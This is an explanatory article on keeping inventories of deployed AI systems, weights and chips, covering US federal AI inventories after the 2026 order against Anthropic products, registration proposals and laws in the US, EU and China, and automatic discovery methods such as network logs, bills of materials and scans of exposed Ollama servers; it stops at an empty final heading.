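# Keeping an accurate inventory of deployed AI systems and model weights

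## What an AI inventory lists and how it goes wrong

An AI inventory, or AI register, is a maintained list of AI models, copies of models, uses of models or AI chips, with facts about each. Companies keep inventories so that their security and legal staff know what they are responsible for. Governments keep them to inform the public and apply the law, and some proposals for international agreements on AI depend on states listing their chips. Owners keep adding, changing, moving and switching off systems, so all these lists stay correct only if somebody notices and records each change. In practice, an inventory already has gaps when its compilers finish it, and it becomes less accurate until they next update it.

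### The unit of account

In late February 2026, President Donald Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, after a dispute over military uses of the technology. Most agencies had to stop at once, while the Pentagon got six months, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Every agency then had to find out which of its systems ran on Claude. The civilian agencies appeared well prepared, since January 28 had been their deadline for publishing inventories of their AI uses for 2025.

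FedScoop reporters reviewed 20 of the inventories for *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a figure they called "almost certainly an undercount". NASA named the model behind two chatbots. The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although a spokesman said that about 100 of the department's engineers had been writing code with Anthropic's products. The Department of Veterans Affairs attributed a cybersecurity tool to a supplier, Andesite AI, and added that the supplier reached Claude through Bedrock, an Amazon cloud service. Without that last detail, nobody reading the list would have connected the tool with Anthropic.

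Agencies can follow the reporting rules and still leave such gaps. The rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) gives each "use case" one line in the inventory. A use case is a particular scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI for its work. The form has fields for the names of the vendor and the system, but not the model. Agencies may also report each of 20 common uses, including generating code, just once, however many offices have them. Programming at the Treasury fits that item, so the department could have followed the guidance fully without naming Claude. The Defense Department, whose military platforms already contained the model, did not have to report at all.

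An inventory's *unit of account* is the kind of thing that gets its own line. Several units are possible because one model can exist as several objects in several places. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. The weights are stored as files, which an operator can copy like any others. To run the model, the operator loads the weights into the memory of one or more AI chips. A *deployment* is a particular use of the model, inside or outside the organisation that made it.

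A hypothetical company with a single model stores six copies of the weights: two in its training cluster, one in a backup archive and three with cloud providers. About 400 chips run the model, and 30 products and internal tools rely on it. If a regulator asks how many AI systems the company has, the company can truthfully answer one, six, 30 or 400. Finding out which customers a faulty model has affected requires the list of 30 deployments. Someone worried about theft needs the list of six copies, and an inspector estimating the company's computing capacity needs the list of 400 chips. None of these lists can be worked out from another without records that link them.

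Governments differ on what AI inventories should list, according to a 2024 review of AI regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis. China requires providers to file algorithms that can influence public opinion, and later extended this requirement to systems that generate text, images and other content. The European Union's AI Act requires the registration of "high-risk" AI systems, a category based mainly on a system's purpose. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and computing clusters above a set capacity. It also required developers to report who owned and possessed the model weights. A company could therefore have one entry in one of these registers, a dozen in another and none in the third, even if all three were accurate.

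### Checking a list in both directions

Once its compilers have decided what counts as one item, an inventory can be judged on three properties. *Existence* means that every item on the list exists. *Completeness* means that every item that exists is on the list. *Record accuracy* is the share of entries whose recorded facts, such as the location, version or person responsible, are still true. An inventory can be good on one property and bad on another. For example, an agency that runs 50 systems and lists only ten of them, all described correctly, has perfect existence and record accuracy but only 20 percent completeness.

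Auditors of physical property test an inventory in two directions. They pick entries from the list and look for the objects, which they call "book to floor". They also pick objects they come across and look for them on the list, which they call "floor to book". The Architect of the Capitol Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Architect of the Capitol's Senate Furniture Program* (2025) used both tests on the desks, chairs and cabinets of the US Senate. Going from book to floor, the auditors drew a random sample of 138 items from a list of 29,603 and found that the recorded location was wrong for 71. Going from floor to book, they chose 24 pieces of furniture in various rooms. Nine were not on the list, and 17 had wrong details in the records (the two groups overlap).

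Because the 138 items were a random sample, the auditors could estimate the error rate for the whole list at about 51 percent, give or take seven points. They chose the 24 pieces by judgement, so finding nine omissions among them proves that the list was incomplete but is a poor guide to how many items it left out. One kind of error can also hide another. When the list gives the wrong room for a desk, the auditor cannot inspect it, and so cannot tell whether it has moved or gone. Staff later found three of the missing pieces from memory.

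An auditor who selects items from an inventory and checks that they exist will never find an omission, however large the sample, because an unlisted item can't be selected. If all 100 listed models exist, the owner could still have 900 more that the list omits. *AS 2315*, an auditing standard for US public companies set by the PCAOB, requires an auditor who suspects omissions to sample from a source that includes the omitted items. For example, to find unrecorded sales, the auditor can start from the company's shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

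An auditor can check a furniture inventory against the building itself, but an AI inventory has to be checked against a substitute, such as bills from cloud providers, payments to model vendors, network logs or delivery records for chips. Comparing the inventory with such a source and explaining every difference is called *reconciliation*. It can reveal an unlisted system only if the source contains some trace of it. Payments to vendors will reveal a department that subscribes to Claude without having listed it, but not an *open-weight model* (one whose weights its developer has published for anyone to download) that an employee has put on a server the organisation already owned. The source must also be independent of the inventory. If the same office compiles both, a system it never heard about will be missing from both.

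### How fast a list goes out of date

*Decay* is the loss of completeness and record accuracy between one update and the next. A simple model of the second kind of loss comes from work on search engines, which keep copies of web pages that go on changing after the copy is made. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, assumed that each page changes at random moments, independently of the others, at a steady average rate. The same assumption can serve for an inventory. Let λ (lambda) be the average number of times a year that something happens to make an entry wrong. The chance that an entry is still right at time t after the last update is then

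e^(-λt).

This is also the share of entries that one would expect to be still right at that moment. Averaging it over the whole interval T between updates gives

(1 - e^(-λT)) / (λT).

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that λ = 0.5, so that something invalidates a typical entry once every two years. The results for different update intervals are:

| Time between updates | Share right just before an update | Average share right |
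|---|---|---|
| Two years | 37% | 63% |
| One year | 61% | 79% |
| Three months | 88% | 94% |
| One month | 96% | 98% |

When updates are frequent, the average share of wrong entries is close to λT/2, so halving the interval roughly halves the error. Going from yearly to monthly updates removes most of the error, so going to weekly updates removes little more. The list is also less accurate than its average late in the cycle. A yearly inventory that is 79 percent right on average is only 61 percent right on the day before its update. Cho and Garcia-Molina define a second measure, *age*, as the time since an out-of-date item stopped matching the original. With yearly updates and λ = 0.5, the wrong entries on that last day have been wrong for about six and a half months on average.

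The model makes two optimistic assumptions. It assumes that every update reflects a fresh and correct look at the system, but an official who copies last year's answer into this year's form corrects nothing. It also assumes that changes are independent, but a single decision can invalidate many entries at once, as the order against Anthropic did. The Office of Personnel Management told FedScoop that it had stopped using Claude shortly after the announcement, and the International Trade Administration said that it no longer used Claude either. Both had described uses of Claude in their inventories for 2025. A supplier can also invalidate hundreds of entries in an afternoon, without its customers knowing, by replacing the AI model inside a popular product. No general figure for λ exists for AI systems, and audits of other equipment have found error rates from negligible to more than half.

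Growth causes omissions even when every existing entry stays correct. If an organisation lists all its 100 systems in January and has 200 by December, the January list covers only half of them. If the entries also decay as in the example above, only about 61 are still correct, so the list accurately describes roughly 30 percent of the systems. Growth on this scale is plausible. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) counted 710 entries in the federal inventory for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, so the list tripled in the first year and grew by about 69 percent in the second.

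Those counts can rise because agencies adopt more AI or because they get better at reporting what they already had, so an increase doesn't by itself show that AI use grew or that the list became more complete. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, studied the 2025 release and told FedScoop that the increase probably came from both, plus an unusually large jump at NASA. Separating the two causes would require starting from the systems in use and checking whether each one was on the list.

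### What the list is for

How much error is tolerable depends on how the owner or the state wants to use the inventory. Convergence Analysis compared model registries with the registers that drug regulators keep, which support reports of side effects, checks on products already on the market, and recalls. In a recall, the harm from omissions grows roughly in proportion to their number. If the developer of a faulty model can reach 95 percent of its deployments, most users are safer than before, though the developer still has to work on the remaining five percent. Superfluous entries do little damage, since each leads only to an unnecessary phone call.

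When a security team learns that a product is leaking data, it needs that product's inventory entry to be correct at that moment, including the version in use, where it runs and who can turn it off. High average accuracy over the year doesn't help if the product changed last week and its entry wasn't updated.

Halting a model is harder, because a single omission from the inventory may defeat the purpose. The Pentagon's attempt to remove Claude is the best-documented case so far. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported a memo of March 6, 2026 that gave commanders 180 days to do so. A second memo in April restarted the 180-day period and moved the deadline to September 29, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors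 to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems, report their findings by August 1, and remove the products by September 1.

The first of these steps was already difficult. Software companies build on one another's products, so the people using an application may not know that it relies on Claude. *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, from the law firm Taft, advised contractors to list tools built on Claude as well as Claude itself, and to check the platforms they bought from others. Contractors also had to certify that the removal was complete. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner said this was really hard for most vendors, who might struggle even to rule out open-source code from Anthropic.

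The Korean journalist 정 (2026), citing the BBC, reported in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. This was later than first planned because the model was part of several systems. The delay is only a rough measure of how poor the records were. Some of it was bureaucratic (the Air Force took until May 21 to issue its own order, which was less than a page long), and replacing a tool takes time even when everyone knows where it is. The Pentagon was also dealing with a supplier that ran a commercial service and with contractors that wanted to keep their contracts. Stopping a model whose weights have been copied is a stricter test of an inventory, since one surviving copy is enough to start the model again.

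A regulator enforcing a law can usually tolerate more omissions than that, provided they are not concentrated among the systems the law is meant to control. It can inspect a sample, punish owners who failed to register and correct the list as it goes. But it cannot accept misclassification, because an owner who records a high-risk system as harmless escapes the duties that come with the high-risk label.

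Under a treaty, the party drawing up the list may have a motive to falsify it. The other parties would then set a limit on how many AI chips can go unaccounted for. They might accept losing track of a few hundred, but not of enough to train a forbidden model, and that limit determines how many sites inspectors have to visit. Errors of existence hardly matter in a recall, but they are serious under a treaty because a chip that a state has declared but inspectors can't find in the building may have gone to an undeclared site.

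There are four views on how to get an inventory that is good enough for such purposes. Supporters of compulsory registration want the law to make owners report their systems and to penalise those who do not. Supporters of automatic discovery trust owners less and would instead find systems from the traces they leave in networks, bills and software. A third group would start with the hardware, having owners or states declare their AI chips and inspectors check the declarations, partly by testing whether the work reported for the chips adds up to the work they could have done. Sceptics of all three say that no list of something so easy to copy will ever be complete, and that effort should go into safeguards that still work when the list is wrong.

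## The case for compulsory registration

Governments learn most of what they know about advanced AI models from what developers choose to tell them. In the best-known proposal for changing this, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) argued that "the wise and legitimate governance of AI begins with registration". Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar who was then advising OpenAI, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Tim O'Reilly is a technology publisher. They pointed out that only the companies building large models knew what they were building and how they had tested it, and that even these companies could only guess about their competitors. Officials therefore could not tell whether a model might help someone break existing laws, such as export controls or limits on biological weapons.

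Under their proposal, anyone developing a model somewhat more capable than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would have to describe its size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office. The developer would not have to hand over the model or pass any test. Developers who gave incomplete or deceptive descriptions would face substantial penalties, including removal from the register. The law would forbid companies, individuals and government bodies from using an unregistered model, so a developer removed from the register would lose its lawful customers.

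In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) places registration in a longer history, borrowing the political scientist James Scott's word *legibility* for a state's ability to see who owns what and who is answerable for it. Tax collectors needed maps of land and fixed surnames, and courts need a company's registered address before anyone can sue it. The United States registers cars, pesticides, medical devices and securities offerings, but it has no register that AI developers as such must join. Hadfield explains that she and her co-authors set their threshold just above GPT-4 because officials knew least about models beyond that point, and that they did not claim danger began there.

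### The 2024 design

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, worked the proposal out in detail, with Hadfield among the authors. A developer would have to register a model that meets any one of these conditions:

- Training took at least 10^26 arithmetic operations.
- The training data contained at least 10^14 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).
- The model uses at least 10^12 parameters at a time when it runs. Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights.
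- Training took at least 10^23 operations, and the model either learned mainly from data about a dangerous field or demonstrably makes work in that field easier. The fields include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that copies or improves itself.

The developer would register before giving the public access to the model. Companies in other industries often have to register earlier. In the US, they register pesticides before making them and new drugs before starting clinical trials. McKernon and colleagues accepted that a model could do harm during testing, or if its weights leaked. They still preferred the later date, because entries made during development would be unreliable and many experimental models never reach the public. Under this rule, a model that a company uses only internally would never appear on the register.

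Each entry would name the legal entity responsible, with contact details, and record whether the model is on the market or withdrawn. It would give the number of parameters and the amount of computing used in training, both to within 10 percent, and the amount of training data to within 5 percent. The developer would outline the model's architecture and main uses, say whether its weights, data and code are public, and describe how it protects them. It would report the results of any safety tests it had run and how it monitors the model after release. McKernon and colleagues left out the location of data centres because a leaked list would help thieves and saboteurs, but inspectors checking a declaration of chips would need those locations.

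One model name can cover many versions. GPT-3 began as eight models and had grown to at least 50 by the time McKernon and colleagues made their proposal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medicines, and lets one application cover several strengths of the same active ingredient. The proposal adapts this approach by letting developers group versions into families. A family's entry gives full details only for the most capable versions. A new version needs a full submission if it exceeds the previous maximum by 20 percent in size, computing or data. For a lesser version, the developer reports only the name. If one member triggers a stricter rule, such as a requirement for better cybersecurity, the rule applies to the whole family, which discourages developers from putting all their models into one.

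Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. The US Commerce Department had just proposed quarterly reports for advanced models. McKernon and colleagues thought these would burden companies for little gain, but they expected yearly entries to be out of date by the end of the year. At the illustrative rate of decay used earlier, half-yearly updates would keep an average of 88 percent of entries correct, compared with 79 percent for yearly updates.

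Only approved officials could read the full entries. The public could look up whether a given model was registered, much as patients can check that the FDA has approved a drug without seeing the confidential trial data. Developers who failed to comply would pay a percentage of their annual turnover or a daily fine. Buyers who used an unregistered model would also pay, in proportion to their size and how much they used the model.

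McKernon and colleagues expected most enforcement to come from buyers, who would have a duty to ask for proof of registration. They modelled this duty on the rules that make banks verify their customers' identities, employers check that staff may work in the country, and pharmacies check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription. A regulator with few inspectors can then rely on checks by thousands of businesses. They thought this would work best between companies, since prosecuting every member of the public who uses a chatbot would waste money.

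Such a register would list models, not deployments, so after a fault the regulator could reach the maker at once but would need the maker's records to reach the users. Hadfield suggests an "off-switch", in which software could verify a model's registration every time a customer's program calls it. Suspending the registration would then quickly halt the model wherever those checks ran. A log of the checks could also serve as a list of deployments, although she does not propose using it that way.

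The thresholds would also go out of date. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. If that rate held, a model that needed 10^26 operations in September 2024, when they published, would need between an eighth and a tenth as many by December 2026. An equally capable new model could then legally stay off the register unless it met one of the other conditions. McKernon and colleagues say officials would have to keep revising the thresholds.

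### What the law requires in December 2026

No country has adopted this design in full. Existing duties are a mixture of registration and reporting. Owners must correct a register entry when the facts change and mark it when the system goes out of use, whereas a report describes one event or moment and nobody has to revise it later. By this definition, the US federal government, the European Union and China have registers, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require reports.

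| Law | What it covers | Who updates it | Cost of an omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Agencies' own uses of AI | The agency, yearly | None stated |
| EU database | High-risk systems, and public bodies' uses of them | The provider or public body, as facts change | For providers, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| China's algorithm filings | Services able to influence public opinion | The provider, within ten working days of a change | A warning, then up to 100,000 yuan and suspended updates |
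| California SB 53 | Safety plans, new frontier models, serious incidents | The developer, who reviews the plan yearly | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety plans, serious incidents | The developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American inventory is based on the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, an executive order from 2020 and a 2025 memorandum, M-25-21, in which OMB replaced the previous administration's rules. Agencies list the uses of AI they are developing, testing or operating. OMB tells them to include a use when in doubt, but exempts national security systems, the intelligence agencies and most basic research. Agencies may keep some details from the public, though not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. They have to update the list once a year, and OMB encourages more frequent updates but doesn't require them.

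When an agency stops using a system, it reports the use as retired in the next inventory and may omit it from later ones. It must never reassign the use's identification number. This makes the number a *persistent identifier*, a label that stays with one item through every update of the list, so OMB can follow a use from year to year. The public often cannot do this, because agencies may delete the numbers from the version they publish.

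OMB's guidance sets no penalty for omissions. OMB also tolerates late inventories. FedScoop reported that the administration first asked for the 2025 inventories by November 4, which fell during a government shutdown, and OMB's final deadline was December 22. The GAO, Congress's audit office, has recommended that 15 agencies update their inventories with required information, but its recommendations carry no fines.

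The EU register covers what *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) calls "a narrow class of AI systems", those for sensitive purposes listed in the AI Act, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Before selling one, the provider enters its contact details, the system's purpose, a short account of its data and logic, the countries where it is available and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities also register their own uses, but private companies do not, so the database will show that a credit-scoring system exists but not which banks use it. Most entries will be public, but those on policing, migration and border control will not.

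The EU postponed these duties in 2026. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products. Only the stand-alone systems go into the database, so the earlier date applies to registration, and the database will probably contain little before then.

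The amendment nearly removed a second group of entries. Some systems serve a listed purpose but do only minor work, such as preparing files for a person to decide on. Their providers may judge for themselves that the system is not high-risk, but they still have to register it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed abolishing this duty. The EU's data protection bodies replied that this would undermine accountability and public trust, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. Parliament and the member states then restored the duty, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) keeps it but shortens the form, and describes registration as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

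A company that wants to escape the rules for high-risk systems is likely to claim that its system does only minor work. If the company has to register that claim, inspectors have a list of everyone who made one and can ask for the assessment behind it. Without the duty to register, a misclassified system would not appear in the database.

The EU deals separately with the largest general-purpose models. Hadfield and colleagues noted that a draft of the AI Act would have put these models in a public database. In the final version, developers instead notify the Commission once, within two weeks of a model crossing a threshold, and the Commission has to publish a list of these models and keep it current.

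China has had a register for longer than either. Convergence Analysis traces it to 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose videos for TikTok's users. Within ten working days of launch, providers must file their name, the field in which they use the algorithm, and a self-assessment. They must also report changes and closures. Later rules extended the duty to generative AI. Providers initially decide for themselves whether their service can influence public opinion, so they could misclassify it, as in Europe.

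California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A list of frontier models compiled from the published reports would show what companies had released, but not what they still ran. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

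Both states come close to the approach that *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recommends, which is to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses. A list of developers is much easier to complete than a list of models or uses, because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and one with $500 million in revenue is hard to overlook. However, even a complete list of developers does not show where their models are.

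### Whether a duty catches those who evade it

Compulsory registration makes it an offence to leave a model out, so the authorities can act without first having to prove that the model is dangerous. Under a voluntary scheme, the omission has no legal significance. An obvious objection to all these schemes is that only honest owners will register. Hadfield and colleagues wrote that most or all of those who complied would mean no harm, but that the duty would help expose "the companies and individuals motivated to evade such threshold requirements".

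This is a good reply as far as it goes, but a register alone cannot expose anyone, since omissions come to light only through an independent source, such as a customer or a former employee. How well the duty deters evasion therefore depends on the chance of detection as well as on the fine. If G is what an owner gains by staying off the register, F the fine and p the chance of getting caught, a purely calculating owner registers only when

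pF > G.

If a European provider would save €150,000 by not registering and faces a fine of €15 million, registration is worthwhile as long as the chance of detection is above 1 percent. In China, an owner who saved 200,000 yuan by not registering would save more than the fine even if detection were certain, so the threat to suspend the service's updates matters more. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of the companies that face it. A large developer that expected a report to delay a profitable product could treat the fine as a cost of business, though it would also have to consider its reputation.

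Requiring buyers to ask for proof of registration makes unregistered developers more likely to be detected, and means they lose sales as well as paying a fine. The EU has adopted a limited version, under which a public authority that finds a high-risk system missing from the database may not use it and must tell the supplier. The EU places no such duty on private buyers, and the American, Chinese, Californian and New York rules do not include a duty on buyers.

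Owners also need to know what they must report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* describes a related duty in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a public software library, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the duty's scope may partly explain why. If a company can plausibly argue that the law did not cover its case, its failure to report is no longer clear evidence of bad faith. Numerical thresholds such as 10^26 operations leave less room for argument than terms such as "high-risk" or "serious incident", though a developer can deliberately stay just below the threshold.

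Some proposals for AI agents, which carry out general instructions by themselves, for example by signing contracts or running code, would reward owners for registering as well as punish them for failing to. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes a scheme by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach in which basic registration gives an agent an identifier, and fuller registration, which states who is responsible for the agent and what data it may use, brings legal protections. AI Frontiers, reporting on proposals informed by an August 2026 workshop that Hadfield co-hosted, also recommends identifiers and registration so that people harmed by an agent can find out who is responsible. A business might join such a register because its trading partners would refuse to deal with an anonymous agent.

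Customers and trading partners can pressure an owner to register only if the owner needs them. A company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers, where no outsider will ask for a certificate. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should cover such internal use. She treated the matter as less pressing because open-weight models were then much smaller than GPT-4, but the best of them are now far more capable than GPT-4 was. Someone secretly running stolen weights has even less reason to register. Prosecutors could also charge the thief with failing to register, but only after someone had found the copy.

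## The case for automatic discovery

An owner can register only the systems it knows about. Security teams keep finding AI tools that no manager approved and nobody listed, so they distrust any inventory that depends on asking people. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026), 82 percent of organisations in one survey found at least one unknown AI agent or workflow in the past year, although 68 percent reported high visibility. These teams prefer automatic discovery, which uses the traces systems leave.

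Employees have long used unapproved technology at work, a problem known as "shadow IT". Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, argue that AI agents make it worse. An agent can write a new tool with almost no effort, and it has the same permissions as the employee who started it, so it can install software and schedule scripts without asking the IT department. Some of those scripts may themselves call a language model. The employee may not know the scripts exist, and so could not declare them even if required to.

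Canale and Soulis add a simple model of how fast such tools accumulate. Let X(t) be the number of unapproved tools per employee in month t. Each month the organisation retires a share d of them, each existing tool creates s new ones on average, and employees create another c with the help of their agents. Then

X(t+1) = (1 - d + s) X(t) + c.

If s is larger than d, the number grows exponentially. With illustrative values of s = 0.10 and d = 0.05, it grows by 5 percent a month, doubling about every 14 months, even if employees create nothing more. If the organisation retires 15 percent a month instead, and c = 0.5, the number settles at c / (d - s), or ten per employee. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of s, so we can't tell from the model whether any real organisation has reached exponential growth. They also point out that an organisation can't deliberately retire a tool until someone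 has found it.

### Weekly scans of US government networks

In October 2022, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2022), made automated discovery compulsory on federal civilian agencies' networks through Binding Operational Directive 23-01. CISA recommends that everyone else follow the directive too. Agencies had until April 3, 2023, to start running automated discovery every seven days, as SecurityWeek reported. They also had to check everything they found for vulnerabilities and be able to repeat both steps on demand. The directive covers any device with a network address and, according to JD Supra, also binds outside organisations that handle information on an agency's behalf.

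These scans can't replace the agencies' yearly AI inventories, because they find devices, not uses of AI. A weekly scan can show that a server exists and needs a software update, while the AI inventory is supposed to record that an office uses the server to sort benefit claims. Agencies send performance data from their vulnerability checks to a government dashboard, so outsiders can't easily tell how many forgotten machines have been found because of the directive.

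### Traces inside an organisation

Many organisations route their employees' internet traffic through a proxy, a server that logs the outside services they contact. Security software then compares the log with a catalogue of known services. Canale and Soulis cite a Microsoft product whose catalogue lists more than 31,000 applications, including AI model providers. The product cannot discover an application that is missing from the catalogue. The log shows that someone contacted a model provider, but not which program did so, so an approved product and an employee's private script look the same if they use the same provider. If the script goes through a reseller, the log shows only the reseller. A model running on the employee's own laptop produces no outside traffic.

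Bills from cloud companies and model providers show what the organisation pays them for, including rented AI chips, but not the free tools its employees use. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey in which 70 percent of employees who regularly used AI at work used free public tools. Bills also omit models inside other companies' products. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs bought its cybersecurity tool from Andesite AI, so any charge for Claude presumably went to Andesite.

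Login records fill some of these gaps. When employees sign in to an outside service with their work accounts, the employer's login system can record the service's name, even if the service is free. Employees who use personal accounts leave no such record.

Programs usually identify themselves to a model provider with an *access key*, a secret string of characters that the provider uses to work out which customer to charge. The provider can log the key, the model and the time of every call. An organisation can also keep its own log by sending all its calls through one gateway. If every deployment has its own key, the log is nearly an inventory of deployments, and an agency with such a log could have listed its direct uses of Claude within minutes of the president's order. But if 12 teams share a key, their deployments appear in the log as one.

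Finally, security staff can examine employees' computers. An ordinary software inventory lists installed products, so it can miss an agent that is just a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed. Microsoft now offers a tool that looks for the running processes of particular agents. It counts each combination of user, device and type of agent as one agent. If 200 engineers each run the same coding assistant on their own laptops, the tool counts 200 agents, whereas a federal agency could report them all as one use case.

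Canale and Soulis wanted to find home-made agents too, so they built Agent Detector, a free program for Windows. It looks mainly for software that is connected to a known AI service and also runs commands on the computer. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary programs. Three of the ordinary programs were exact copies of agents, except that they contacted a service that had nothing to do with AI. The researchers ran each test five times and compared the results with those of three simpler detectors:

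| What the detector looks for | Agents found in most runs, out of 12 | Ordinary programs wrongly flagged, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Names of known AI products | 0 | 0 |
| A script that is online and runs commands | 9 | 4 |
| Any program that is online and runs commands | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The two detectors that relied on behaviour flagged all three copies, because the copies behaved exactly like agents. They also flagged a routine installation of programming tools. To tell an agent from such software, a detector has to identify the service at the other end of the connection. Somebody therefore has to maintain a catalogue of AI services, which goes out of date like any other list.

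Agent Detector's perfect score flatters it. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same tests, and they scanned each agent within seconds of starting it. In normal use the program scans once an hour. When they scanned an agent that worked in short bursts at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times. If each scan had that chance independently of the others, eight hourly scans in a working day would find the agent at least once with a probability of

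1 - (25/40)^8 ≈ 98%.

Scans are not always independent, though. In one set of five runs, the agent and the scanner both ran on regular schedules, and the scanner missed the agent every time because every scan fell during the same pause in the agent's cycle. The scanner also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds. Weekly or hourly discovery works only for systems that last long enough for a scan to catch them, and many small AI tools don't last that long.

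### Bills of materials

A manufacturer's bill of materials lists a product's parts. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes how programmers adapted the idea for software, so that organisations know which components they run and where those came from. An *AI bill of materials* also lists models and datasets. A buyer could use one to trace a model hidden inside somebody else's product, which is difficult with the other sources.

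In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), a group of national cybersecurity agencies, published a voluntary list of the minimum contents of a software bill of materials for AI, in seven groups. The list includes each model's name, version and producer, any earlier model it was built from, and the outside services the system calls. It also includes a *hash*, a short code computed from a file such as the weights, which changes if anybody alters the file. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* advises buyers to request these bills from suppliers, including suppliers of AI software and online services.

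How useful these bills are depends on what model developers write down. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), Erfan, Ryan and Rahman used an automatic tool to produce bills for 97,940 models that each had more than 100 downloads on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The average bill scored 54 out of 100 for completeness. Every bill had the required basic fields, but only 73 percent stated a licence and 39 percent named any datasets. On average, the bills contained about a fifth of the desired information on matters such as testing and limitations.

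Missing information about a model's limitations matters less for an inventory, because tracing a model after a fault depends more on its name and version. A bigger problem is that a bill of materials describes a product but does not show who is running it. An organisation therefore needs a good list of its products before it can use bills of materials to find Claude inside them.

### Models exposed on the internet

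Outsiders can find some models without help. Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. By default only that computer can connect to it, but some common installation methods expose it to the internet, and it doesn't require a password. A researcher can send a request to every address on the internet and get a list of models from each Ollama server that replies.

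Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, searched for open Ollama servers almost every day for a year. They found 10,473 on the first day, in February 2025, and 16,059 on the last. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses. About 26 percent of these appeared on only one day, half on no more than five days, and a tenth on 90 days or more. Each day about 6 percent of the servers disappeared and a similar number of new ones appeared. If all servers were equally likely to disappear, a list would lose about a third of its entries within a week. The real loss would be smaller, because servers that last for months make up much of any day's list.

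A count depends heavily on how long the researchers watch. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint study with the scanning company Censys, found 175,000 exposed Ollama hosts over 293 days, of which 23,000 produced most of the activity. Readers could mistake the larger number for the number of servers open at one time. Counting addresses can also count the same computer twice if its address changes.

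A count of AI systems also depends on which software is classed as AI. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release* (Hinton, 2026) reports that Censys found 267,915 servers exposing AI-related software in July 2026, 63 percent more than nine months earlier. Exposed industrial control systems rose by only 4 percent over the same period, according to *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). But n8n, an office automation program that began without AI, made up more than 40 percent of the AI total, and some of those servers may have no model connected to them.

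Researchers who find a server often cannot tell who owns it. Xu and colleagues found no names attached to 57 percent of the addresses. Hosting companies know their customers, and ten companies accounted for 47 percent of the observations, so a regulator could reach many owners through a few firms. Even the models listed on a server may not be the owner's work, since strangers can load models onto an open server and the owner may not notice. KIberblick's *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (2026) reported that the security company Rapid7 had scanned 7,675 open Ollama servers in November 2026 and found signs of outside access on 4,209 of them.

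These scans cover only servers that anyone can reach. Xu and colleagues checked one port, a numbered entry point on each computer, and only the older type of internet address, IPv4. The scans miss any Ollama server whose owner has changed its port or put it behind a firewall. The counts therefore include only servers left open carelessly or deliberately, and they don't help estimate how many private copies exist.

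### Matching the traces

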